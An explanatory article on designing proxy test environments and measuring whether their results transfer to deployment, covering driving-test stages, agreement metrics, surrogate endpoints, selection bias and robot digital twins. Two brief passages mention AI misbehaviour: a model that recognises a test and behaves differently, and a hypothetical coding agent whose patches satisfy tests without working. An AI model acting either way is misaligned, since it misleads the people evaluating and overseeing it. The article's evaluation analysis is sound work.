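# Designing test environments between simulation and deployment so that their results carry over

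## What is a proxy environment, and what does it mean for its results to transfer?

A proxy environment is a test setting that developers use in place of the real one to predict what a system will do there. Examples include a simulated kitchen in which a robot's control program picks up simulated cups, a private copy of a shopping site that no customer can reach, and a closed track with a dummy pedestrian. Another is a sandbox, an isolated computer on which an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) can delete files without harming anyone. The target deployment is the real setting, with its actual users, over the period the developer cares about. Results transfer when a measurement in the proxy agrees with the same measurement in the target deployment.

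Developers build proxies to find faults before deployment, because trials in the target deployment are slow, expensive and hard to repeat, and some of them can injure people. But every proxy leaves something out. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) presented SIMPLER, a set of simulated robot tasks, and conceded that a simulator will "always be an imperfect proxy". The missing parts matter only if they would change the developer's decision.

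### From simulation to full deployment

Makers of self-driving cars have split the path from simulation to deployment into unusually fine steps. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed one practitioner at each of nine companies, and nearly all described some version of the following sequence. Model-in-the-loop testing runs a mathematical model of the driving function in a simulated world. Software-in-the-loop testing replaces that model with the actual code. Hardware-in-the-loop testing runs the code on the car's own electronics and feeds them artificial signals. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing uses the whole car while some of its surroundings stay simulated. The car is then tested on a proving ground, and finally on public roads.

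Each step adds something the previous one could not include. One interviewee reported that a driving model may behave differently after engineers convert and shrink it to fit the car's computer, which no test of the original model could reveal. Hardware adds delays and faulty components, the proving ground adds real sensors and weather, and the public road adds other people.

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) illustrate these losses in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, which studied a single scenario in which a car turns right while a pedestrian hesitates in the crossing. They ran 1,294 variants of it in simulation. On a test track, about eight people spent half a day setting up the equipment and another half a day completing about 25 runs. The track runs were also less repeatable. In five runs of one variant, the closest distance between car and pedestrian ranged from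 3.4 to 14.4 metres. They used a dummy as the pedestrian because of the risk of a collision, which happened in another run.

Online software is usually tested first in a staging environment, a copy of the service without real users, where engineers can break things freely. They have to invent the requests, however, and, as the traffic-routing project Istio points out, invented cases often fail to match real use. Shadow traffic addresses this by sending copies of live requests to the new version. Snowflake's *Shadow traffic for gateways (Preview)* (2026), a release note from a cloud data company, describes the usual arrangement, in which the primary version answers every request, a chosen percentage of requests also goes to a shadow version, and no client receives the shadow's answers. This protects users from bad answers, but the developer doesn't learn how users would have reacted to them,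 and pays to process the same request twice. Copied requests that charge a credit card also need special handling so that the customer isn't charged twice.

The next stage is the canary release, in which engineers release a change to part of the live service for a limited time and compare it with a control group that lacks the change. A mistake now affects real people, though only a few. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter for engineers who run online services, justifies this risk on the grounds that test environments never match production completely, so some defects will get through whatever the earlier tests found. If the canary looks healthy, engineers deploy the change fully.

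Language model developers have a stage that resembles shadow traffic but uses old requests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took past conversations with an earlier model and had an unreleased model write the next reply.

The order of stages is a habit more than a rule. The practitioners whom Song and colleagues interviewed go back to simulation whenever the software or the scenarios change, and they treat the stages as sources of different evidence, none of which replaces another. (Seven of the nine came through the researchers' own contacts, and all were describing their own companies' practice, so this is a picture of what practitioners report.)

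### Three claims that a proxy can support

A developer with two candidate versions may only need to know which is better. A proxy has ranking transfer if it puts competing systems in the same order as deployment does. Li and colleagues aimed for this and explicitly did not aim for a one-to-one reproduction of real behaviour, since a robotics researcher testing design changes mostly needs to know whether a change helped.

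A warehouse manager deciding how many people to keep on hand to rescue stuck robots needs the success rate itself, which a ranking doesn't provide. A proxy that gives the same success rate as deployment has level transfer. Perfect level transfer guarantees the correct ranking, but approximate level transfer does not. If the proxy overstates the worse system's success rate by five points and understates the better one's by five, it will rank them in the wrong order even if their true rates are eight points apart.

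The third claim is that some serious harm stays below a threshold, say one event per 100,000 trips. This is a claim about a level, but it needs other evidence because the events are too rare to turn up in an ordinary sample. A harm that occurs once in 1,000 trials will not appear in about 90% of 100-trial runs. Average success is also a poor guide, since a robot that drops fewer cups may still be the one that hits somebody with its arm. Testers therefore look for such failures with deliberately hard or hostile cases. Williams and colleagues use these stress tests only for rare dangers and estimate rates from their replayed conversations. A failure in a stress test proves that the failure is possible, but the share of stress tests that fail cannot be used as a forecast, because the tester chose the cases for their difficulty.

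### Measuring the agreement

Suppose a laboratory has three policies, which in robotics are learned programs that turn observations into actions. It measures each policy's performance on a real robot and in a simulator.

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Absolute error | Multiplicative error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% | 70% | 10 points | 1.17 |
| B | 50% | 80% | 30 points | 1.60 |
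| C | 20% | 40% | 20 points | 2.00 |

The absolute error |S − R|, where S is the simulated success rate and R is the real one, averages 20 points here. S exceeds R in every case, so the simulator overstates success by 20 points on average.

The multiplicative error is the larger of S/R and R/S, so 1 means perfect agreement and 2 means that one rate is double the other. Williams and colleagues use this measure for misbehaviour in language models because absolute error can hide large relative differences between the rates of rare events. If a proxy predicts 2 incidents per 100,000 conversations and deployment produces 10, the absolute error is only 0.008 percentage points, but the multiplicative error is 5. A count of zero would make the ratio infinite or undefined, so they replace each rate K/N (K incidents in N conversations) with (K + ½)/(N + 1). However, the multiplicative error depends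 on which outcome the tester counts. Policy B's success rate is off by a factor of 1.6, but its failure rate, 50% in reality and 20% in simulation, is off by a factor of 2.5.

Neither of these errors compares the policies with one another. For that, researchers most often report the Pearson correlation coefficient, which measures how close the pairs of rates lie to a straight line:

r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √[Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² · Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)²]

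Here R̄ and S̄ are the averages. The result ranges from −1 to 1 and is about 0.88 for the three policies. This is fairly high, even though B scores highest in the simulator and A is the best policy on the real robot.

Pearson's r also doesn't measure whether simulated success rates match the real ones in absolute terms. A simulator that halved every real rate, giving 30, 25 and 10%, would still get a perfect r of 1. *SimFoundry* (2026), a paper on generating simulated scenes for robots, describes r as capturing "score-level agreement", but r only measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, and any upward-sloping line gives an r of 1. Li and colleagues add that a simulator can rank every policy correctly and still get a lower r because the relationship is curved, and that when all the policies are about equally good, small chance differences in the real trials can change r a lot.

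Spearman's rank correlation replaces the rates with their ranks. For N policies with no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(N(N² − 1)), where d is the difference between a policy's two ranks. In the example, it is 0.5. It works for curved relationships but ignores how far apart the rates are. Swapping policies at 60% and 50% lowers the correlation as much as swapping policies at 60% and 59%, although the second mistake hardly matters.

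Li and colleagues proposed the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, to put the margins back:

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · 1[the simulator orders i and j wrongly]

The last factor is 1 when the simulator puts two policies in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. The MMRV is therefore the average, over all policies, of the largest real gap between each policy and any policy it is misordered with. A and B are in the wrong order and their real results differ by 10 points, so each contributes 0.10. C is ordered correctly and contributes 0. The MMRV is 0.20/3, or about 0.067, where 0 would mean no misordering.

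Whether an MMRV of 0.067 is good depends on what the laboratory wants to do. If it deploys B, which ranks first in simulation, its real success rate is ten points lower than it would be with A. Adding seven weak policies that the simulator ranks correctly lowers the MMRV to 0.02, but B still ranks first and the loss is still ten points. That loss is the more useful number for picking a single policy. However, MMRV's small penalty for swapping A and B may be reasonable, because the ten-point difference may be noise. With 50 real trials of each policy, the standard error of the difference is also about ten points, so a measure that penalised the swap heavily would often be penalising a chance difference.

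Recent papers tend to report several measures. *H2RBench* (2026), a benchmark for robots that learn partly from human demonstrations, reports Pearson, Spearman and MMRV. It computes the two correlations over 16 pooled method-task pairs, and MMRV at the task level. Pooling matters because, if some tasks are easy both in simulation and on the real robot and others are hard in both, the correlation will be high even if the simulator's results don't distinguish between methods.

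### False passes and false alarms

Many stages end in a gate, a pass condition that the developer sets in advance. A false pass is a system or test case that passes in the proxy but fails in the target deployment. A false alarm is one that fails in the proxy but would have passed in deployment.

If the laboratory requires 55% success, A and B both pass in simulation, but B is a false pass. Raising the simulated bar to 75%, to allow for the average overstatement of 20 points, makes things worse, because B still passes at 80% while A, the only policy that is good enough in reality, now fails at 70%. Correcting for the average does not fix errors that differ from system to system. Even where the errors are uniform, moving the bar reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. Google warns its engineers that strict criteria stop healthy releases and loose ones let bad releases through.

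Fremont and colleagues counted both false alarms and false passes, using a test track in place of the road. They called a run unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. Of eight runs of cases that were unsafe in simulation, five were also unsafe on the track and three were false alarms. Of 15 runs of cases that were safe in simulation, 14 were also safe on the track. The other was a false pass, a near miss in which the distance fell to 1.94 metres, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation.

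Both of the test cases behind the eight runs produced unsafe behaviour on the track, one in two runs out of four and the other in three out of four. An engineer who dismissed either case would therefore have been wrong, even though the other three runs were individually false alarms. The 14 out of 15 is also less reassuring than it sounds, because only about 2% of the simulated variants, roughly 26, were unsafe. If one in 15 of the other 1,268 went wrong on the track, there would be some 85 false passes, against perhaps 16 dangers that the simulation had correctly flagged. The true number of false passes is probably much lower, since ten of the 15 runs came from cases chosen for being close to the unsafe region, and the single failure was one of those ten. But even a low rate of false passes in such a large group can mean that the simulation misses most of the dangerous variants.

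False alarms are easier to find than false passes, because the developer has a failure to examine. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running each failing case in three simulators and treating it as a real defect only if it fails in all of them. This assumes that the simulators do not share a flaw, and it does nothing about false passes. *Mind the Gap!* (2021), an experiment with a small-scale self-driving car, found that some failures of the driving network appeared only in the physical world. The only way to catch these is to send some passing cases on to the next stage. The paper suggests starting with those in which the network was least certain in simulation.

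### Validation for a use

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines validation as finding out how accurately a model represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses", so a model can be valid for one use and not for another. A NASA handbook on applying the standard (2026) gives the example of airflow calculations that treat air as a perfect gas. This assumption holds at many ordinary flight speeds but can break down in the heat around a spacecraft entering an atmosphere.

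The same is true of simulators for learned systems. The practitioners Song and colleagues interviewed accept a simulator for testing how a car plans its path but would reject the same simulator for testing how it sees, because shadows and reflections are hard to reproduce. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared five robot policies in several simulators and on real robots. In one simulator, the rank correlation with the real-robot results was 1.0 when the researchers reworded the instructions and 0 when they altered the lighting and image quality. Whether that simulator is accurate therefore depends on which change the robot will face.

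The handbook turns this into a procedure. Before comparing the model with measurements, the developer writes down what would count as acceptable agreement, since people who have already seen the results, and are short of money or time, can easily call them good enough. One match between model and measurement is only "point validation". Repeating the comparison across many conditions establishes a domain of validation, the range of inputs over which the model has agreed with reality. If the developer tuned the model to fit real data, they must hold some of that data back, or the check will only confirm the tuning. Each later user then compares a proposed use with the uses that this evidence permits. Work outside the domain is sometimes unavoidable, especially in exploration, and the handbook allows it with extra caution about errors. It also urges developers to widen the domain with more validation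 tests whenever they can. Measurements from later operation can also widen it if they match the predictions.

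## Why do results from a proxy environment fail to carry over?

A success rate measured in a proxy environment depends on which tasks the tester chose, how the environment responded to each action, what the tester counted as success, and how many systems the tester tried before reporting the best one. Any one of these can make the rate differ from the one in deployment, even when the other three are perfect, and fixing one usually doesn't help with the others.

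### Different inputs

A proxy can reproduce every kind of task faithfully and still overestimate performance if it has a larger share of easy tasks than deployment does. Suppose a system completes 95% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones in both settings. If 80% of the proxy's tasks are easy, the system scores 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 40 = 84%. If only half of the tasks in deployment are easy, it completes 67.5% of them, so the proxy's estimate is 16.5 points too high.

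The mix of easy and hard tasks can also change which system ranks higher. A competing system that completes 85% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones scores 80% on the test suite, which is lower than the first system, but 72.5% in deployment, which is higher. The competing system ranks higher whenever hard tasks make up more than a third of the total.

A developer who knows the real mix can correct for it. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when researchers may apply a causal finding from one population to another, a property they call transportability. In their first example, researchers have run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the treatment would do in New York, where people are older on average. They take the effect in each age group from Los Angeles and the size of each age group from New York:

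P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P\*(z)

In the formula, x is the treatment, y is the outcome and z is the age group. The star marks New York, and do(x) means that the experimenters assign x instead of letting people choose it. For a developer, x is the system under test, y is success, z is the type of task, and the star marks the target deployment. Applying the formula to the proxy's two success rates with the 50/50 mix gives 67.5%, the correct success rate.

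The formula holds only if the system succeeds equally often on each type of task in the proxy and in deployment. A "hard" task in the proxy has to be as hard as a "hard" task in deployment. The condition also fails if a model recognises the test and behaves differently during it.

The developer's choice of z matters a great deal. Pearl and Bareinboim replace age with language skill, which correlates with age but has no effect of its own on the outcome. If the two cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers just acquire the skill younger, the Los Angeles result applies to New York unchanged, and reweighting by skill would make it wrong.

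The same thing can happen to a test suite. Suppose the developer records the length of each request but not its difficulty, and all the hard requests in the suite happen to be long. Success is then 95% on short requests and 40% on long ones. In deployment, half of the requests are long, but only because users paste in more text, and the share of easy requests is still 80%. The suite's unadjusted success rate of 84% was correct, and reweighting by length would wrongly lower it to 67.5%. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that this case cannot be distinguished from the one in which reweighting is right using data on x, y and z, so the developer has to know why the mix of lengths differs.

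The weights can also be wrong when the system itself influences z. For example, if a new chatbot gives vague answers and users respond with more follow-up questions, the number of turns depends partly on the chatbot. The right weights are then the ones that the new chatbot would produce in deployment, and logs from the old chatbot don't contain them.

Reweighting also reduces precision. With 100 test tasks, 20 of them hard, the standard error of the overall rate is about 2.9 points at the original mix and 5.6 points at 50/50, because the 20 hard tasks now make up half of the weight. If a type of task never appears in the proxy, as is usually the case with rare, severe failures, there is no rate to reweight.

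### Different responses from the environment

Each action a robot or an agent takes changes the situation it faces next, so a small difference between how the proxy and the deployment environment respond can grow over a run of many actions.

The standard way to bound this growth uses total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event in the two environments. Suppose that the next state in the proxy and the next state in reality differ in total variation by at most ε, whatever the current state and whatever the system does. Then, over H steps, the success rates differ by at most

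1 − (1 − ε)^H

The reasoning comes from Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. For every possible next state, take the smaller of its two probabilities, and add these up. The sum is the overlap between the two environments, and after one step it is at least 1 − ε. Each further step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε of the overlap that was left, so after H steps at least (1 − ε)^H remains. Outside the overlap anything can happen, and at worst all of that probability is success in the proxy and failure in reality. (This requires the same policy in both environments, and a definition of success that testers can read off the final state.)

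With ε = 0.001 and H = 300, the bound is about 26 percentage points. To guarantee a gap of at most 5 points over 300 steps, the developer would need an ε of about 0.00017. Older versions of the argument added up the errors, which gives a similar bound of 30 points at 300 steps. At 3,000 steps, however, adding gives an impossible 300 points, while the formula above gives 95.

A robot reaches this worst-case bound if its gripper never drops the cup in simulation but, in reality, drops it with probability 0.001 at every step and can never pick it up again. Simulated success is then 100% and real success is 74%. Lobel and Parr use the same construction, a small chance at each step of entering a state the system can't leave, to prove that their related bound on total reward can't be tightened. For the gap to get this large, the proxy has to be wrong by the full ε at every step, always in the direction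 that makes the system look better, and the system must never recover.

Most systems can recover from some errors by observing what happened and reacting. If the robot sees the cup fall and retrieves it nine times out of ten, the gap shrinks from 26 points to 3.

Feedback can also amplify small differences between simulation and reality. Suppose that each step multiplies the existing difference between the simulated and real positions of the gripper by a factor set by the control loop, then adds 0.01 mm. With a factor of 0.9, the loop keeps correcting and the difference settles at 0.1 mm. With a factor of 1, it reaches 3 mm after 300 steps. With a factor of 1.02, which might happen if the real motors respond late and the controller overcorrects, it reaches about 19 cm after 300 steps.

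This is consistent with the bound, but it shows how little use the bound is to a roboticist. If both environments are deterministic, two next states that differ by 0.01 mm are different states, so the total variation is 1 and the bound allows a gap of 100 points. Total variation is also hard to estimate, so people measure the one-step error in some other way, and the guarantee doesn't cover their measure. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which concerns simulators learned from data, attributes much of their reputation for compounding errors to this mismatch. Another common mistake is to estimate ε as an average over the states that occur in simulated runs. The bound needs ε to hold in every state, including the rare ones that a system reaches only after something has gone wrong.

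A proxy environment often predicts how systems will rank better than it predicts how well each will perform, because all the systems face the same flaws. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), a robot manipulation benchmark, simulation overstated every policy's success by 9 to 31 points, yet comparisons between policies carried over. Because the overstatement varied so much, policies only a few points apart could still swap ranks.

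### A measure that tracks the goal without carrying its cause

A developer can match the tasks and the environment exactly and still measure the wrong thing. Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades because they often can't wait for the outcome they care about. They measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as blood pressure in place of heart disease.

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, argued that correlation with the true outcome is not enough. A surrogate should be a variable for which a test of "the treatment has no effect on the surrogate" is also a valid test of "the treatment has no effect on the true outcome". Prentice turned this into a condition on the rate λ at which the true outcome occurs at time t:

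λ(t; S(t), x) = λ(t; S(t))

S(t) is the patient's surrogate history up to t, and x is the treatment. Among patients with the same surrogate history, the treatment must make no further difference to the outcome. The surrogate must also help predict the outcome, since otherwise a coin toss could qualify as a surrogate.

The condition fails if the treatment affects the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate. One of Prentice's examples is a cancer drug that shrinks tumours but has life-threatening side effects. A surrogate is therefore valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure may be a valid surrogate for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol.

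The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a grim example. After a heart attack, patients who have frequent premature heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Certain drugs suppress those beats, but it was unknown whether they also prevented deaths. Veeva's registry entry, *cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial cast*, describes a double-blind trial that began in June 1987 at 27 centres and was meant to include 4,400 patients.

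Before the randomised comparison, doctors gave the drugs openly to see which patients' premature beats they suppressed. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients had entered this phase by the end of March 1989, and a drug had suppressed the beats in 1,727 of them. Only those patients went on to receive the drug or a placebo at random, so a drug had already passed its proxy test in every patient who entered the comparison.

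After ten months on average, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (7.7% against 3.0%; relative risk 2.5, 95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The investigators stopped both drugs in April 1989. They continued with a third, moricizine, until August 1991, when they stopped it too because of excess deaths. Premature beats predicted death and the drugs suppressed them, but the drugs probably also harmed patients in a way that counting beats did not capture.

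Fleming and DeMets reviewed this problem in *Surrogate end points in clinical trials: are we being misled?* (1996).

Software has the same problem. Take a coding agent that developers judge by whether its patches pass a set of automated tests:

| | Patches that pass | Passing patches that work | Failing patches that work | All patches that work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old version | 60% | 90% | 10% | 58% |
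| New version | 80% | 60% | 10% | 50% |

The new version's patches pass the tests 20 points more often than the old version's, but they work 8 points less often. A passing patch is now less likely to work, perhaps because the new version writes code that satisfies the tests and little else. If passing patches were as likely to work as before, 74% of the new version's patches would have worked. The tests still look like a sensible measure because, for both versions, a patch that passes is much more likely to work than one that fails.

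Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule it out. Higher values of the surrogate must go with better outcomes, the treatment must not lower the surrogate anywhere in its distribution, and, at any given surrogate value, treated patients must do at least as well as untreated ones. The coding agent violates the third condition.

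Nobody can check that last condition without measuring the true outcome. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) describes a situation in which an earlier study measured both the surrogate and the outcome, but a new study measured only the surrogate. A developer with deployment data on the old version and only proxy results for the new one is in the same position. The need to measure the true outcome is partly why *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for trial planners, rates Prentice's criteria as important in concept but of limited use in practice.

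A surrogate can also stop working because people have started to rely on it. In Pearl and Bareinboim's example, once a trial has shown that cholesterol predicts heart disease, manufacturers look for ways to lower cholesterol directly, and the relationship the trial measured may no longer hold.

### Selection on the proxy

Developers usually test several systems and keep the one with the best score, which tends to be a system whose score overstates its true performance.

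Suppose each candidate's proxy score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both vary between candidates with a standard deviation of 5 points. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.1 points. The best of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top scorer among 20 candidates appears about 13.2 points better than the average candidate. Half of the variance in scores comes from true quality, so on average about 6.6 points of that lead are real and the other 6.6 are error.

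Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the general formula. In the simple case above, the expected overstatement is

(1 − h²) · σ · κ_K

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from true quality, and κ_K is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. The overstatement grows with the number of candidates. With 1,000 candidates the winner would appear 22.9 points above average and truly be about 11.5 above.

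Selecting by proxy score is still worthwhile here. With 20 candidates, picking at random would gain nothing on average, and a perfect proxy would gain about 9.3 points. A developer who picks the top-scoring candidate makes a decent choice but badly overestimates how good it is.

Part of the error may be sampling noise, which more trials reduce. The rest may come from the proxy itself, and more simulated runs won't reduce it. For example, a simulated floor with too much grip can make one style of walking work better than it would on a real floor.

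Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, ranks language models by users' votes between pairs of answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that some companies could test several variants privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 private variants between January and March 2025. To see the effect of chance, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked in between. The difference was within the margins of error, which were about 20 points either way, but a company that published only the higher score would have ranked four places higher.

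Repeated tuning makes the problem worse because the developer builds each new candidate from the last winner. Whatever inflated the winner's score can pass to its successors, and each round can inflate the score further. Automatic optimisers are especially likely to inflate scores this way. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) warned in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* that an optimiser can exploit a simulator's modelling errors and learn behaviour that damages the real robot. They randomly varied the simulator's physical parameters during training and used an estimate of the remaining bias to decide when to stop.

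Hu and Tang measured the effect of repeated tuning by having language models rewrite their own instructions for up to 20 rounds. They kept a rewrite whenever it scored better on a fixed set of test items, and checked the results on 600 items not used for selection. After the first round, only 4 to 39% of rewrites were real improvements, depending on the setting. With 16 test items, the test scores overstated the gain from rewrites accepted in the first round by 9.1 points on average, and the accumulated overstatement was 13.6 points after 11 to 20 rounds. With 256 test items, the accumulated overstatement was 1.7 points.

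The same thing happened with GEPA, an existing program that optimises instructions automatically. Selecting on 16 items, it showed a gain of 38.8 points on a question-sorting task where the real gain was 19.2, and a gain of 18.8 points on bank customers' queries where the real gain was 1.2. (GEPA's developers report results on separate test sets, so this doesn't impugn their published figures.)

Reusing a test set isn't always so damaging. *The Ladder* (2015), a paper on machine learning competitions, explains that analysts who only check whether a new entry is well above their previous best learn little about the test set, so they have little to overfit to. Hu and Tang found something similar. Rewrites accepted later overstated their gains by less than would be expected with a fresh test set, perhaps because a lucky earlier winner had set a high bar. A larger test set didn't always produce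 a better system either. It did for some of the models that rewrote their own instructions, but GEPA's real gain on question sorting was about 19 points whether it used 16 items or 256.

Developers can detect overfitting to particular test items by scoring the starting and final versions on items that weren't used in tuning. In Hu and Tang's experiments, 64 such items removed the average bias with about a tenth of the resources used for tuning, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. This method doesn't detect overfitting to the proxy itself. If a walking robot has learned to rely on a simulated floor's extra grip, it will find the same grip in every new simulated trial, so the developer has to test it on a real floor to detect the problem.

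## How well do robot simulators predict the real robot?

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian and colleagues (2020) tested nine navigation programs on a robot in a laboratory and in a replica of the laboratory, which they built from a scan in the simulator Habitat. The correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18, largely because the programs had learned to exploit a flaw in the simulator that let them slide along walls and take shortcuts that a real robot can't. After the researchers changed the simulator's settings, the correlation rose to 0.84.

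An older defence against such flaws is domain randomisation, which varies friction, mass, lighting and textures during training so that a policy can't depend on any one value. This can make a policy more robust, but it doesn't predict how well the policy will do on a particular robot in a particular room. To predict that, researchers now build a digital twin, a simulation matched to one physical setup. The better twins rank policies roughly in order of real-world success, though the evidence for this usually comes from only three to eight policies at a time. Most of these twins also overstate how often policies succeed.

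### How to build a digital twin

Builders often begin with the arm's motion. A simple joint controller applies a torque of k(q\* − q) − d·v, where q\* is the commanded angle, q is the actual angle, v is the joint's speed, and k and d are the stiffness and damping. To find k and d, the builder records a series of commands on the real robot along with the positions x₁, …, x_T that the gripper reached. The builder then replays the same commands in simulation, which gives positions x̂₁, …, x̂_T, and searches for the values that minimise

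Σₜ ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ(k, d)‖²

The replay ignores the simulated camera, so errors in the images can't affect the fit. Li and colleagues fitted SIMPLER's controllers this way.

The type of command sent to the robot matters too. In *POLARIS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues presented a system of the same name that turns videos of real scenes into simulations. They chose policies that command joint positions rather than joint velocities because errors accumulate less. A small velocity error adds to the position error at every step, whereas a position command gives the arm a new target each time.

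Friction and mass are harder to recover from recorded motion. An object that slides to a stop on a level table travels v²/(2μg), where v is its starting speed, μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravitational acceleration. This distance depends on friction but not on mass, so to find the mass, the builder has to weigh the object or record how it responds to a known force. Many builders use default values instead. PolaRiS uses the physics engine's default contact settings and estimates each object's mass from a standard density unless the user enters one.

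The next step is to match the camera images. SIMPLER used a form of green-screening, which pastes the simulated robot and objects onto a photograph of the real background. This takes little effort and gives the policy a realistic view, but it works only for a fixed camera. Many current robots also have a camera on the wrist, and a single photograph can't show the background from a moving viewpoint.

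PolaRiS therefore reconstructs the whole scene in 3D. The user films the background and the robot separately, for two to five minutes each, with a printed calibration board in view to fix the scale and orientation. Software estimates the camera positions and then fits many small, flat, coloured discs until an image rendered from them reproduces the video, a technique called Gaussian splatting. It then extracts a solid surface from the discs. The physics engine uses the surface to calculate contacts, and the simulator renders images from the discs. The discs that make up the robot are attached to its links, so they move when the joints move. A separate model generates the loose objects from photographs. A new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work and usually less than an hour in all.

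*SimFoundry* automates more of this. From one video, it estimates depth, cuts out one object at a time and fills in the hole behind it, generates a 3D shape for each object, and places the shapes in the scene. A model that interprets images and text estimates each object's mass and friction. The pipeline then separates any objects that overlap and checks that the scene is stable. The whole process takes about five minutes per object. Another three minutes of manual adjustment per object raised geometric accuracy scores from 0.81–0.92 to 0.93–0.99, where 1 is perfect.

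Even a good reconstruction has missing shadows and odd textures that can cause a policy trained on real images to make mistakes. When Jain and colleagues tested the effects of images and physics separately, the images appeared to be the larger source of error. They removed much of this error by briefly training each policy on simulated data before testing it in simulation. The data came from about 350 demonstrations in which people remotely controlled the simulated robot. These took place in 15 scenes, none of which shared objects or tasks with the test scenes. Each policy trained for 1,000 steps on batches of 10% simulated data and 90% its original data. Without this training, the simulated results correlated too weakly with the real ones to rank the policies, but too much of it also weakened the correlation.

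Jain and colleagues ran the original policies in reality and the retrained ones in simulation, so the two tests did not use quite the same policies. This is reasonable for a ranking if retraining helps every policy adapt by a similar amount, but one of the five adapted noticeably less well than the others. The researchers suspect this is because its underlying model had no earlier training on robot data.

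A learned video model is an alternative to physics simulation. It takes the current camera image and the robot's next actions, and generates the images that should follow. The policy uses those images to choose its next actions, and the cycle repeats. A person or another model then judges whether the generated video shows success. The developer doesn't have to build shapes or measure friction, but the generated objects may not obey physics.

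### Where simulation ranked policies correctly

SIMPLER was the first large test of these ideas for robots that handle objects. Li and colleagues ran more than 1,500 paired evaluations of policies in simulation and reality and found that the simulated results tracked the real ones well on the setups they had matched.

Jain and colleagues ran 600 real trials, 20 for each of five policies in each of six environments, and over 93,000 trials in simulation. They scored partial progress, such as reaching or lifting an object, as well as completion. The Pearson correlation between simulated and real scores averaged 0.83. The simulated scores did not match the real scores in absolute terms, and the researchers say there is still much room to improve this.

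They also randomly varied the simulator's controller settings by up to 10% and its friction and mass by up to 20%. Every policy did worse, but the correlation stayed at 0.76 or above. This is encouraging for a developer who can't measure friction precisely, though the result doesn't cover larger errors.

The same policies' scores on LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark that does not copy the real scenes, predicted little about their real performance. Nearly all the policies scored between 90 and 95% on LIBERO but ranged from weak to strong on the real robot, so the benchmark couldn't separate good policies from bad ones. The researchers had trained the policies on LIBERO's own data and used about ten times as much computing power as for PolaRiS, so a lack of effort doesn't explain why LIBERO predicted less well.

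*SimFoundry* reports a mean correlation of 0.911 and an MMRV of 0.018 over seven tasks, without first training the policies on simulated data. PolaRiS's correlation was more than 0.59 lower in the same test. But that test left out the brief training PolaRiS depends on, so it shows that SimFoundry's scenes need less adaptation, not that SimFoundry is better than PolaRiS used as intended.

SimFoundry's success rates carry over less well than its rankings. In a separate experiment with one existing policy and two versions trained on SimFoundry's data, simulated success was 2 to 16 percentage points higher than real success. On tasks included in the training data, the three policies succeeded 30, 51 and 61% of the time in simulation and 28, 45 and 46% on the real robot. The ten-point gap between the best two in simulation shrank to one point on the robot.

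*SO-101 Bench* pairs simulated and real trials in the most detail, using a cheap tabletop arm and its simulated twin. The researcher recreated 45 simulated layouts on a real table by projecting the objects' outlines into the overhead camera's view. Five systems then attempted each layout once in simulation and once in reality. Four were policies trained on simulated demonstrations and on no real data from that setup. The fifth was an agent that used a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to write code controlling the arm and one of the four policies, Galaxea 0.5, to grasp objects.

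| System | Simulated success | Real success | Overstatement | Real failures that succeeded in simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% | 20 points | 10 of 16 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% | 13 points | 11 of 21 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% | 31 points | 17 of 34 |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% | 31 points | 15 of 37 |
| MolmoAct2-SO101 | 24% | 16% | 9 points | 4 of 38 |

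The order is exactly right, but simulation predicted individual failures much better than individual successes. Of the 126 attempts that succeeded in simulation, only 69 (55%) also succeeded on the real robot. Of the 99 that failed in simulation, 89 (90%) also failed on the real robot. Some of the disagreement must be chance, since each system tried each layout only once in each setting. But 57 attempts succeeded only in simulation and 10 succeeded only in reality, a difference far too large to be explained by chance alone.

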